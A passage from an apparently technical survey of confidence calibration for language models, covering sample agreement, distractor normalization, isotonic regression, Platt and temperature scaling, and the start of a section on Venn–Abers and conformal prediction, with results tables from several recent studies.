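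## Using agreement among sampled answers as confidence

Agreement among sampled answers gives a confidence score without a fitted recalibration map. The user samples k replies to a question and groups them by meaning. The largest group supplies the final answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence score. The model generates each reply independently, so the score does not depend on the model's rating of an answer it has already given.

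Suppose a model replies 20 times and 14 replies agree. The confidence is 14/20 = 0.7. This estimates how often the model would give that answer over many more samples, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

The long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. Fifty samples would reduce the standard error to 0.065. The estimate also runs slightly high, because the user picks the largest group after seeing the samples. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the larger group holds 59% of 20 samples on average. More samples shrink both errors, but they only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, which may be wrong.

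The score also depends on the grouping rule. Separating "Seattle" from "Seattle, WA" makes confidence too low, and merging different answers makes it too high. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, reduce each reply to a short answer, using text rules for numbers and a second language model for full sentences. Outside mathematics, the second model then judges which short answers match.

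Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the model's logits before each token is drawn. A low temperature makes replies agree more often even though the model has no more information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured this effect in models that read another model's internal activations and name a secret word it has learned. With 20 samples per question, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 reduced the Qwen3-8B version's ECE from 0.33 to 0.06, while its accuracy fell only from 42% to 40%. The best temperature ranged from 1 to 2 across four models. Five labelled secret words were enough to choose it by matching average agreement to accuracy.

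### Why next-token training could calibrate meanings

Ordinary training does not require a model's sample shares to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the match can still arise in a base model, one trained only to predict text. This training minimizes cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text.

Suppose that on some questions 70% of a model's samples share one meaning, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving probability from every wording of its favourite answer to the other answers. Cutting the total from 0.7 to 0.6, without changing the relative probabilities of the wordings within each group, would reduce the average loss per question by

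$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Training that minimizes loss should make this change if it is easy to learn. In general, the change multiplies the probability of each answer z to question x as follows and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most common meaning} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

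Here c is the share of the most common meaning, and τ can be any function of c with values between −1 and 1, so it is in effect a recalibration map with no fixed formula. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no change of this form lowers its loss on the questions.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused, but only weaker claims have been proved. It must also explain how a model that writes one token at a time could lower the chance of giving any answer that means "Paris". The model would have to adjust its first token, so it needs an internal estimate, from the question alone, of how its answers will divide among meanings, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. The researchers prove that a model with such estimates throughout its answer needs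 only a small extra computation to make the change, but not that the model will learn that computation in training.

Under the theory, a model should therefore be calibrated when it was trained with cross-entropy loss, the questions resemble its training text, and it can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing. Questions built around common misconceptions may not resemble the training text in the required way. Training that rewards preferred answers uses a different objective, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. Step-by-step reasoning often fails the last condition, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

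### Base models, assistants and step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and measured a smoothed version of ECE.

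Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, suggests that the type of tuning matters. The base version and a version tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

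Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 12 of 20 samples reach the right number and the other eight contain different mistakes, confidence is 0.6 even though the majority answer is very likely correct. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

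A further experiment tested whether models could predict their own answers. The researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the answers the original model would give. When the add-on predicted these well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Predictions were poor mostly when the original model reasoned step by step. This supports the proposed mechanism, though it is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset.

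The theory offers no guarantees for instruction-tuned assistants, which are what most users talk to. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who drew 50 samples per question from three GPT-4.1 models released in 2025. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rows cover overlapping but not identical sets of about 180 questions.

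| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 80% | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |

GPT-4.1's sampled answers reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the recorded cases, so a rule that accepted answers at that level would have accepted most of its mistakes. Participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody logged the exact model versions. But when Ding reran 48 questions with one prompt and logged versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% against 82%), although both models were 48% accurate.

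GPT-4.1 mini was already overconfident without step-by-step prompting. The prompt raised accuracy and left agreement almost unchanged, which narrowed the gap between them and reduced ECE. This result does not necessarily contradict Nakkiran and colleagues.

Asking a second model may not help much. In a smaller, exploratory check, Ding found similar overconfidence in Claude models up to Opus 4.7. For the two smaller model tiers, GPT and Claude chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

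### Questions with several correct answers

Disagreement among sampled answers suggests error only if the answers contradict each other. Suppose a user asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol and 18 of 20 replies say acetaminophen. Confidence, measured as the share of replies giving the most common answer, is 0.9. If the user instead asks for any over-the-counter headache drug, six replies may say acetaminophen and twelve ibuprofen. Eighteen replies are still right, but confidence is only 0.6.

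This example comes from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark called MACE to measure the effect. MACE has 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. Every question follows a template, such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the form of the question.

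The researchers tested 15 confidence methods on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement across 20 sampled answers and obtained P(True) by asking the model whether its answer was correct.

| Number of correct answers | Accuracy | Agreement | P(True) | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 94.8% |
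| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.0% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.4% | 92.3% |

Average agreement goes from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them. A recalibration map that uses only the agreement score cannot correct the confidence for both single-answer and multiple-answer questions, because the same score corresponds to a different accuracy for each.

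The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues helps explain this result. It concerns the probability of matching the particular answer in the text. If two correct answers each appear half the time, a model that gives each one half the time predicts the text perfectly. But a grader who accepts either answer would find the model underconfident.

As a correction, Wang and colleagues propose Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA). In its full form it groups the samples by meaning, adds up the token-based probabilities within each group, drops groups below a threshold and sums the rest. A simpler version worked about as well. It needs no grouping and adds up the probabilities of all k sampled answers s₁ to s_k:

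$$\text{SCA} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(s_i)$$

SCA's AUROC was 80.5% on single-answer questions, against 80.2% for agreement. On the full mixture, SCA had a small but statistically significant advantage, 76.7% against 75.3%.

SCA is a ranking score rather than a probability, since it counts repeated answers each time and can exceed 1. If a model gives one wording 90% of the time, about 18 of 20 samples will have that wording, and together they add about 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 to the score. If the model splits that 90% equally between two correct answers, those samples add only about 18 × 0.45 = 8.1. The score still halves, which may be why the improvement is small. Any method that uses only the samples and their probabilities has this problem, because a model split between two right answers can produce the same pattern as one split between a right answer and a wrong one.

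Checking an answer separately could in principle tell these cases apart, and P(True) fell less as the number of correct answers grew. But its AUROC on the full mixture was only 66.7%, so it was worse than agreement at finding this model's mistakes.

### Distractor-Normalized Coherence

Separate checks are more informative when the model also checks rival answers. A model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though at most one claim can be true. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) attributes this to suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt.

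Their method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCo), uses the excess to correct the score:

1. The model answers the question and generates rival answers, called distractors. If token probabilities are available, a search finds the most probable alternatives. Otherwise the user asks for a list.
2. The model rates the main answer and each distractor in separate prompts, so that it cannot simply make the numbers add up to 100%.
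3. A language-inference model gives less weight to distractors that repeat one another or do not contradict the main answer.
4. The user divides the main answer's confidence by the weighted total.
5. The user averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main answer.

If f(a) is the rated confidence in the main answer a, and w(d) is the weight of distractor d, the normalized confidence is

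$$f_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a) + \sum_d w(d)\, f(d)\bigr)}$$

For example, a model may give 0.9 to its answer and 0.7 and 0.4 to two fully contradictory alternatives. The total is 2.0, so the normalized confidence is 0.45. If four of five samples agree with the answer, the final score is (0.45 + 0.8)/2, or about 0.63. The maximum in the formula prevents division by a total below 1, which could occur if the list missed a plausible answer.

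On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence was higher on average when its main answer was wrong, as the suggestibility explanation predicts. The last step combines how likely the model is to generate an answer with how highly the model rates it. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

The table compares methods without any fitted map. Agreement uses ten samples, and DINCo uses five samples and five distractors. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

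| Model and questions | P(True) | Agreement | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.233 / 0.780 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.065 / 0.808 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.303 / 0.713 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
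| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

DINCo improves on agreement in every row. For Qwen3-8B, agreement did not match DINCo even with 100 samples, because sampling error was not the main problem. But averaging does not always improve calibration. For Qwen3-1.7B, normalized confidence alone had an ECE of 0.084, and averaging it with the overconfident agreement score raised the ECE to 0.177.

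DINCo also worked on claims in generated biographies, where Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.162 using agreement. The method depends on weights from the inference model. Without them, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.097 to 0.130.

Token probabilities also matter. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's text output, DINCo's ECE was 0.161, still better than agreement, but its AUROC fell to 0.605, well below agreement's 0.750. In that setting, plain agreement would be the better way to find likely mistakes.

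DINCo might handle questions with several correct answers, because it gives little weight to distractors that do not contradict the main answer. The tests on TriviaQA and SimpleQA do not show whether it does, since those questions generally have one correct answer.

### What agreement costs and when it needs a map

Generating twenty samples takes about twenty times as much compute as generating one, plus the calls needed to group them. Reasoning models use the most, since they may write thousands of tokens per attempt. Fewer samples are often enough, and Torrielli and colleagues found that ten gave most of the benefit. With labelled data, they got similar calibration from a rescaled token probability, which takes one generation. A system that uses agreement to choose a hedge for a finished answer must also decide how many samples to draw.

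Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do the repeated sampling in advance. The model answers each calibration question twice, and the researchers record a 1 if the answers match and a 0 if they do not. A single match reveals little about one question, but the share of matches among many questions with similar token probabilities estimates their average agreement. Isotonic regression uses these records to fit a map from token probability to expected agreement, so a later question needs only one answer.

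This map requires no correctness labels, and it improved calibration across nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But Zollo and colleagues point out that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct. A map that perfectly predicted GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA would still give an average confidence of 89% to answers that are right 48% of the time.

Correcting that gap requires labels. A small graded sample is enough to detect a large gap, since accuracy measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. For GPT-4.1, a map with a single bin for agreement of 80% or more would replace those scores with about 52%. The map would have to raise confidence for a base model reasoning step by step, while a base model that answers directly may not need one.

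Fitting a calibration map to agreement scores can make calibration worse. Torrielli and colleagues fitted maps to agreement scores from their Qwen3-8B model at temperature 1. When they split the data at random, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.067 to 0.029, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.024. When they fitted the maps on ten secret words and tested them on ten others, both methods raised ECE from 0.061 to 0.094. Some words were harder than others, and the maps were fitted to the accuracy on the first ten. If later questions may differ in difficulty from the graded ones, a well-calibrated agreement score can be safer to use without a map.

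## Isotonic regression on mathematical questions

Isotonic regression assumes that answers with higher raw confidence are right at least as often as answers with lower confidence. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed it for calibration in 2002. To fit the map, sort n graded answers from the lowest raw score to the highest and let Y_i be the correctness label of answer i. The corrected scores r_1 to r_n are the solution to

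$$\min_{r_1, \dots, r_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n$$

The sum divided by n is the Brier score on the calibration set, so no other non-decreasing map has a lower Brier score on those answers.

### Pool adjacent violators

A short procedure called pool adjacent violators finds the exact solution:

1. Sort the answers by raw score and put answers with the same score into one block. Each block's value is the share of its answers that are right.
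2. Look for two neighbouring blocks where the one with lower raw scores has the higher value.
3. Merge those two blocks and set the new value to the accuracy of all the answers in them.
4. Repeat until the values never decrease. A merge can lower a block's value below that of the block before it, so the procedure has to check backwards as well as forwards.

For example, suppose that five answers have these scores and labels:

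| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Correctness label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The values start as the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The only violation is between the second and third answers, where the value falls from 1 to 0. Merging them gives a block with one right answer out of two, so both get 0.5. The sequence 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 never decreases, so the procedure stops.

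The map also has to cover scores that were not in the calibration set. Zollo and colleagues give each new score the fitted value of the nearest observed score, even if the new score is outside the observed range. In the example, a new answer with a score of 0.85 would get 0.5, and one with 0.60 would get 0.

Because the corrected score never decreases as the raw score rises, the map keeps the order of the raw scores except where it creates ties. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the answers used to fit it. In the example, the raw scores rank five of the six pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. The exception is the right answer at 0.80 and the wrong one at 0.90. The map ties these two, which counts as half a correct pair, so AUROC rises to 0.92.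 On new answers, a tie may instead merge two scores that were in the right order.

### Certainty from a few answers

Berta and colleagues also prove that the fitted map has zero calibration error on its own calibration set. This follows from the procedure, since each corrected score is the accuracy of its block. But it says little about new answers. In the example, the map gives 100% confidence to every future answer with a score of 0.95 or more, on the evidence of two right answers. If the answer at 0.99 had been wrong, the fitted values would have been 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, so a single label moves the top score from 1 to 0.5. (Venn–Abers prediction uses this sensitivity to produce a range of probabilities.)

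Isotonic regression can produce fitted values of exactly 0 and 1 with a calibration set of any size. If the answer with the highest raw score is right, it and any right answers directly below it get a value of 1. Likewise, if the answer with the lowest score is wrong, it and any wrong answers directly above it get a value of 0. Fitted values of 1 are somewhat less likely for language models because their scores often tie near the top, and a large tied group usually contains a mistake. A wrong answer at 100% confidence has the maximum squared error of 1 in the Brier score and an infinite cross-entropy loss.

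*Beyond ECE* (2026) reports this kind of problem in XGBoost classifiers rather than language models. It measured how much confidence fell on wrong predictions and on that basis rated 6 of 15 datasets as risky before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

One remedy is Laplace smoothing, which Berta and colleagues use in their version of the method. A simple form adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to each block. The values in the example become 0.33, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Another remedy is to require a minimum block size. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten answers per bin for histogram binning but sets no minimum for isotonic regression.

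The method is limited in how closely it can follow the labels, because blocks with different values need different fractions of right answers, and small blocks can produce only a few fractions. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) use this to calculate the largest possible number of distinct fitted values in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*. Their formula gives 13 for 50 answers and 89 for 1,000.

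From this limit they derive a bound on isotonic regression's ECE for new answers. It is the first such guarantee that assumes nothing about how scores relate to accuracy, only that the new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration set. With n graded answers, the bound shrinks at a rate of about n to the power −1/6, so halving it takes roughly 64 times as many answers. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling, because it gives each distinct raw score its own corrected score, and without further assumptions there may never be enough answers at any one corrected score to check its accuracy. Platt scaling can still do better on real data, since this result concerns the worst case.

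### Five models on arithmetic problems

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested isotonic regression on five small open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and Qwen3-4B. The models solved word problems from the datasets GSM8K, the simpler SVAMP, and GSMHard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final number, which a program compared with the reference answer.

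The researchers took confidence from three places:

- **Answer tokens:** the average probability of the tokens in the final number.
- **Whole sequence:** the average probability of all the tokens, including the reasoning.
- **Self-verification:** the P(True) score for the finished answer.

They also tried a geometric mean for the first two scores, which is more sensitive to a single improbable token. A sixth score measured how much the probabilities of the answer tokens changed when random parts of the network were switched off.

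Before recalibration, confidence measured on the answer tokens was much too high. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of the GSMHard problems, but its answer-token ECE was 0.622, which implies an average confidence of about 97%. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Once a model has written "8 − 7 = 1", it is nearly certain to write "1" as the final answer, whether or not subtracting 7 from 8 was the right step. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, averaging over the whole sequence gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, average token probabilities began at about the same level in right and wrong responses and diverged as the reasoning went on.

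Ma and colleagues then fitted isotonic regression and a parametric method on separate calibration questions: 7,473 for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP. The parametric method was temperature scaling for answer tokens and Platt scaling for self-verification. The table gives ECE on the test questions of the two larger datasets.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Answer tokens, raw | Isotonic | Temperature | Self-verification, raw | Isotonic | Platt |
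|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.057 | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 78% | 0.218 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 26% | 0.725 | 0.027 | 0.105 | 0.251 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, GSM8K | 65% | 0.304 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.315 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
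| DeepSeek-R1 8B, GSMHard | 32% | 0.637 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.634 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96% | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81% | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.049 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94% | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70% | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 | 0.285 | 0.091 | 0.092 |

For averaged answer tokens, isotonic regression beat temperature scaling in all 15 combinations, including the five on SVAMP. Some of the differences could be due to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the 95% intervals around 0.064 and 0.091 overlap because there were only 400 test questions.

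For self-verification, isotonic regression had the lower ECE in six combinations and Platt scaling in eight, with one tie. Isotonic regression's advantage on answer tokens may therefore be largely due to the weakness of temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. *Wired for Overconfidence* reports similar results for verbalized confidence. With Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, the raw ECE of 0.568 fell to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. On code revision, where a model edits code in response to a reviewer's comment, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that isotonic regression, histogram binning and Platt scaling differed in ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

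Recalibration also removed most of the differences in ECE between scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, raw ECE was 0.622 for averaged answer tokens, 0.457 for the averaged whole sequence and 0.333 for self-verification. After isotonic regression, all three were between 0.055 and 0.064. A high raw ECE is therefore a poor reason to reject a score if labels are available. How well the score separates right answers from wrong ones matters more.

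The Brier scores are less impressive than the ECE figures suggest. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression on answer tokens lowered the Brier score from 0.298 to 0.217, but giving every answer a confidence of 0.701, the model's accuracy on the test questions, would have scored a slightly better 0.210. The corrected scores were better than the raw ones mainly because their average was closer to the accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the corrected scores carried some information about individual answers, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.145 for a constant confidence.

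Platt scaling had the same problem with self-verification. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the fitted curve turns a raw score of 0.5 into 0.61 and a raw score of 0.999 into 0.70, so nearly every answer gets about the same confidence. This explains how the ECE could be as low as 0.016. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, the fitted slope was negative, so answers with higher raw confidence get lower corrected confidence. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order this way.

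### When the correction raises the error

Isotonic regression raised ECE in 8 of the 90 combinations of score, model and dataset. In all eight, the raw ECE was below 0.06, so it had little room to fall. The largest increase was for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, where self-verification ECE rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

Noise in the fit is an unlikely cause, given 7,473 calibration answers. Isotonic regression left this model with almost the same ECE, from 0.074 to 0.076, for self-verification and all four token-probability scores. That would happen if the model were about 7 percentage points more accurate on the calibration questions than on the test questions, because an isotonic map's average output on the calibration set always equals the accuracy there. The calibration questions came from GSM8K's public training set, which the model may have seen in training. This explanation is uncertain because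 Platt scaling also matches the calibration set's average accuracy, yet it lowered the ECE to 0.044.

### How many labelled answers the map needs

Ma and colleagues also fitted maps for Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token scores on random calibration samples of different sizes. Fifty examples were enough to greatly reduce ECE on all three datasets. GSMHard needed fewer examples than GSM8K and SVAMP.

Fifty examples can be enough because the raw scores cluster near 1, so the map mainly estimates the accuracy of the answers in that cluster. With 50 answers and a true accuracy of 35%, the standard error of this estimate is 6.7 points, which is small compared with the 62-point overconfidence on GSMHard. On GSM8K the standard error is 5.4 points, but the overconfidence is only 17 points, so noise cancels much more of the gain. Fifty answers also leave the shape of the map uncertain.

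The researchers attribute the difference to harder questions exposing more confident mistakes. Fifty random GSMHard answers from Llama-3.1-8B would contain about 32 mistakes, and fifty GSM8K answers about 9. The shortage of mistakes is worse for more accurate models. Qwen3-8B solved 97.2% of SVAMP problems, so a random sample of 50 has about a one-in-four chance of containing no mistakes. Isotonic regression would then give 100% confidence to every future answer, as would temperature scaling.

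Ma and colleagues suggest choosing calibration examples so that more of them are mistakes. The map would then underestimate the probability that an answer is correct, unless each answer were weighted in the least-squares sum to correct for the oversampling. A researcher would also have to grade answers to find the mistakes, which offsets some of the benefit, but could avoid this by sampling more of the questions that look difficult.

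### Moving a map to other questions

In the next experiment, Ma and colleagues fitted a map on one dataset or model and used it unchanged on another. The table shows ECE for averaged answer tokens. "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B.

| Map fitted on | Map used on | No correction | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
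| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |

Maps fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard with both models and both methods. Both models are accurate on GSM8K, so those maps lower confidence only a little, far less than is needed on GSMHard. Maps fitted on GSMHard lower confidence a great deal, which is too much for easier questions.

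Llama's fitted temperature was 2.37 on GSMHard and 1.82 on GSM8K. Using the GSMHard temperature on GSM8K raised ECE by 0.213, while the same transfer with isotonic regression raised it by 0.189.

For Qwen, the transfer from GSMHard to GSM8K added 0.242 to ECE with isotonic regression and reduced it by 0.011 with temperature scaling. The two datasets gave Qwen similar temperatures, 4.48 and 3.90, so the choice between them made little difference. The isotonic map carried over the accuracy on GSMHard. If its corrected confidence was too low throughout GSM8K, it averaged about 63% there, while 94% of the answers were right. Temperature scaling was safer here partly because it corrected less, leaving an ECE of 0.131 on GSMHard itself, compared with 0.077 for isotonic regression.

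But a parametric formula does not guarantee a safe transfer. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's GSM8K temperature of 3.90 to Llama, ECE rose to 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero. Dividing the logits by 3.90 spreads probability over every token in the vocabulary, and Llama's logits were evidently too close together for the answer tokens to keep much of it.

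### What flexibility costs when the question mix changes

Other experiments suggest that letting the map's shape vary adds little to the error caused by a change in questions. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, fitted maps on 500 GSM8K questions and applied them to MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives Brier scores for the answer-token probabilities of two small models. The last column is for isotonic regression fitted on 250 labelled MATH questions.

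| Model | No correction | Isotonic, from GSM8K | Platt, from GSM8K | Isotonic, from MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.160 |

The two imported maps did equally well, helping one model slightly and hurting the other. Labels from the right dataset made a bigger difference than the choice of method. (Dey and colleagues also propose a way to fit the map without labels from the new dataset.)

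Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran a broader test with language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. Eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters gave confidence scores in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization. The researchers fitted each calibration map on 24 items from one domain and applied it to another, for 448 transfers. Isotonic regression worsened the Brier score in 33% of transfers, Platt scaling in 34% and temperature scaling in 13%.

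Isotonic regression is much more flexible than Platt scaling, so flexibility alone cannot explain this pattern. Both methods can shift the average confidence to match the accuracy in the first domain, but that average may be wrong for the second. Temperature scaling of a single yes-or-no score cannot shift the average as freely because it never moves a score past 0.5. This restriction makes it less accurate in the first domain but also limits the harm it does in other domains.

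Calibration fitted on another domain can do more harm when a judge's raw scores are already good. Afrin and Shihab also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a raw Brier score of 0.232, compared with an average of 0.414 for the open judges. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised its score by 0.052 on average, while fitting on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by 0.052. These results come from one judge and 56 transfers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

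A change in the mix of questions can make a calibration map inaccurate even when each type of question stays the same. Suppose a user fits isotonic regression to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on an equal mix of GSM8K and GSMHard. Raw scores are close to 1 on both datasets, so the map would give most answers about 59%, the average of 82% and 35%. If GSM8K later makes up 90% of the questions, accuracy rises to 78% and the map is 19 points too low. No choice of shape for the map can prevent this, because the raw scores do not distinguish the two datasets.

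A small graded sample of the new questions can reveal such a gap. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is at least as large as the difference between accuracy and average corrected confidence. A small difference does not establish good calibration, because overconfidence at some scores can cancel underconfidence at others.

The same labels can also be used to fit a new map. In the main test, temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain worsened the Brier score in only 9% of transfers and had the largest average improvement of any method tested. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single parameter, is a reasonable start with so few labels, and isotonic regression becomes more attractive as the number of labels grows.

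## Venn–Abers and conformal prediction for yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions

As the five-answer example showed, isotonic regression can give 100% confidence on very little evidence. Venn–Abers prediction returns a pair of probabilities instead, and conformal prediction returns a set or range of answers. Both methods have guarantees that hold for a calibration set of any size, even if the raw scores are badly calibrated.

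The guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling calibration and test examples together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so does a random split of a fixed set of questions. Exchangeability fails if the later questions are harder or cover different topics, or if someone changes the model or the prompt after calibration.

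Suppose 99 calibration examples and one new example each have a score, with no ties. If the examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has exactly a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires no assumption about how the scores relate to accuracy.

### Fitting the map with both labels

Vovk and Petej (2014), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, include the new answer in the isotonic fit. Its correctness label is still unknown, so the method tries both:

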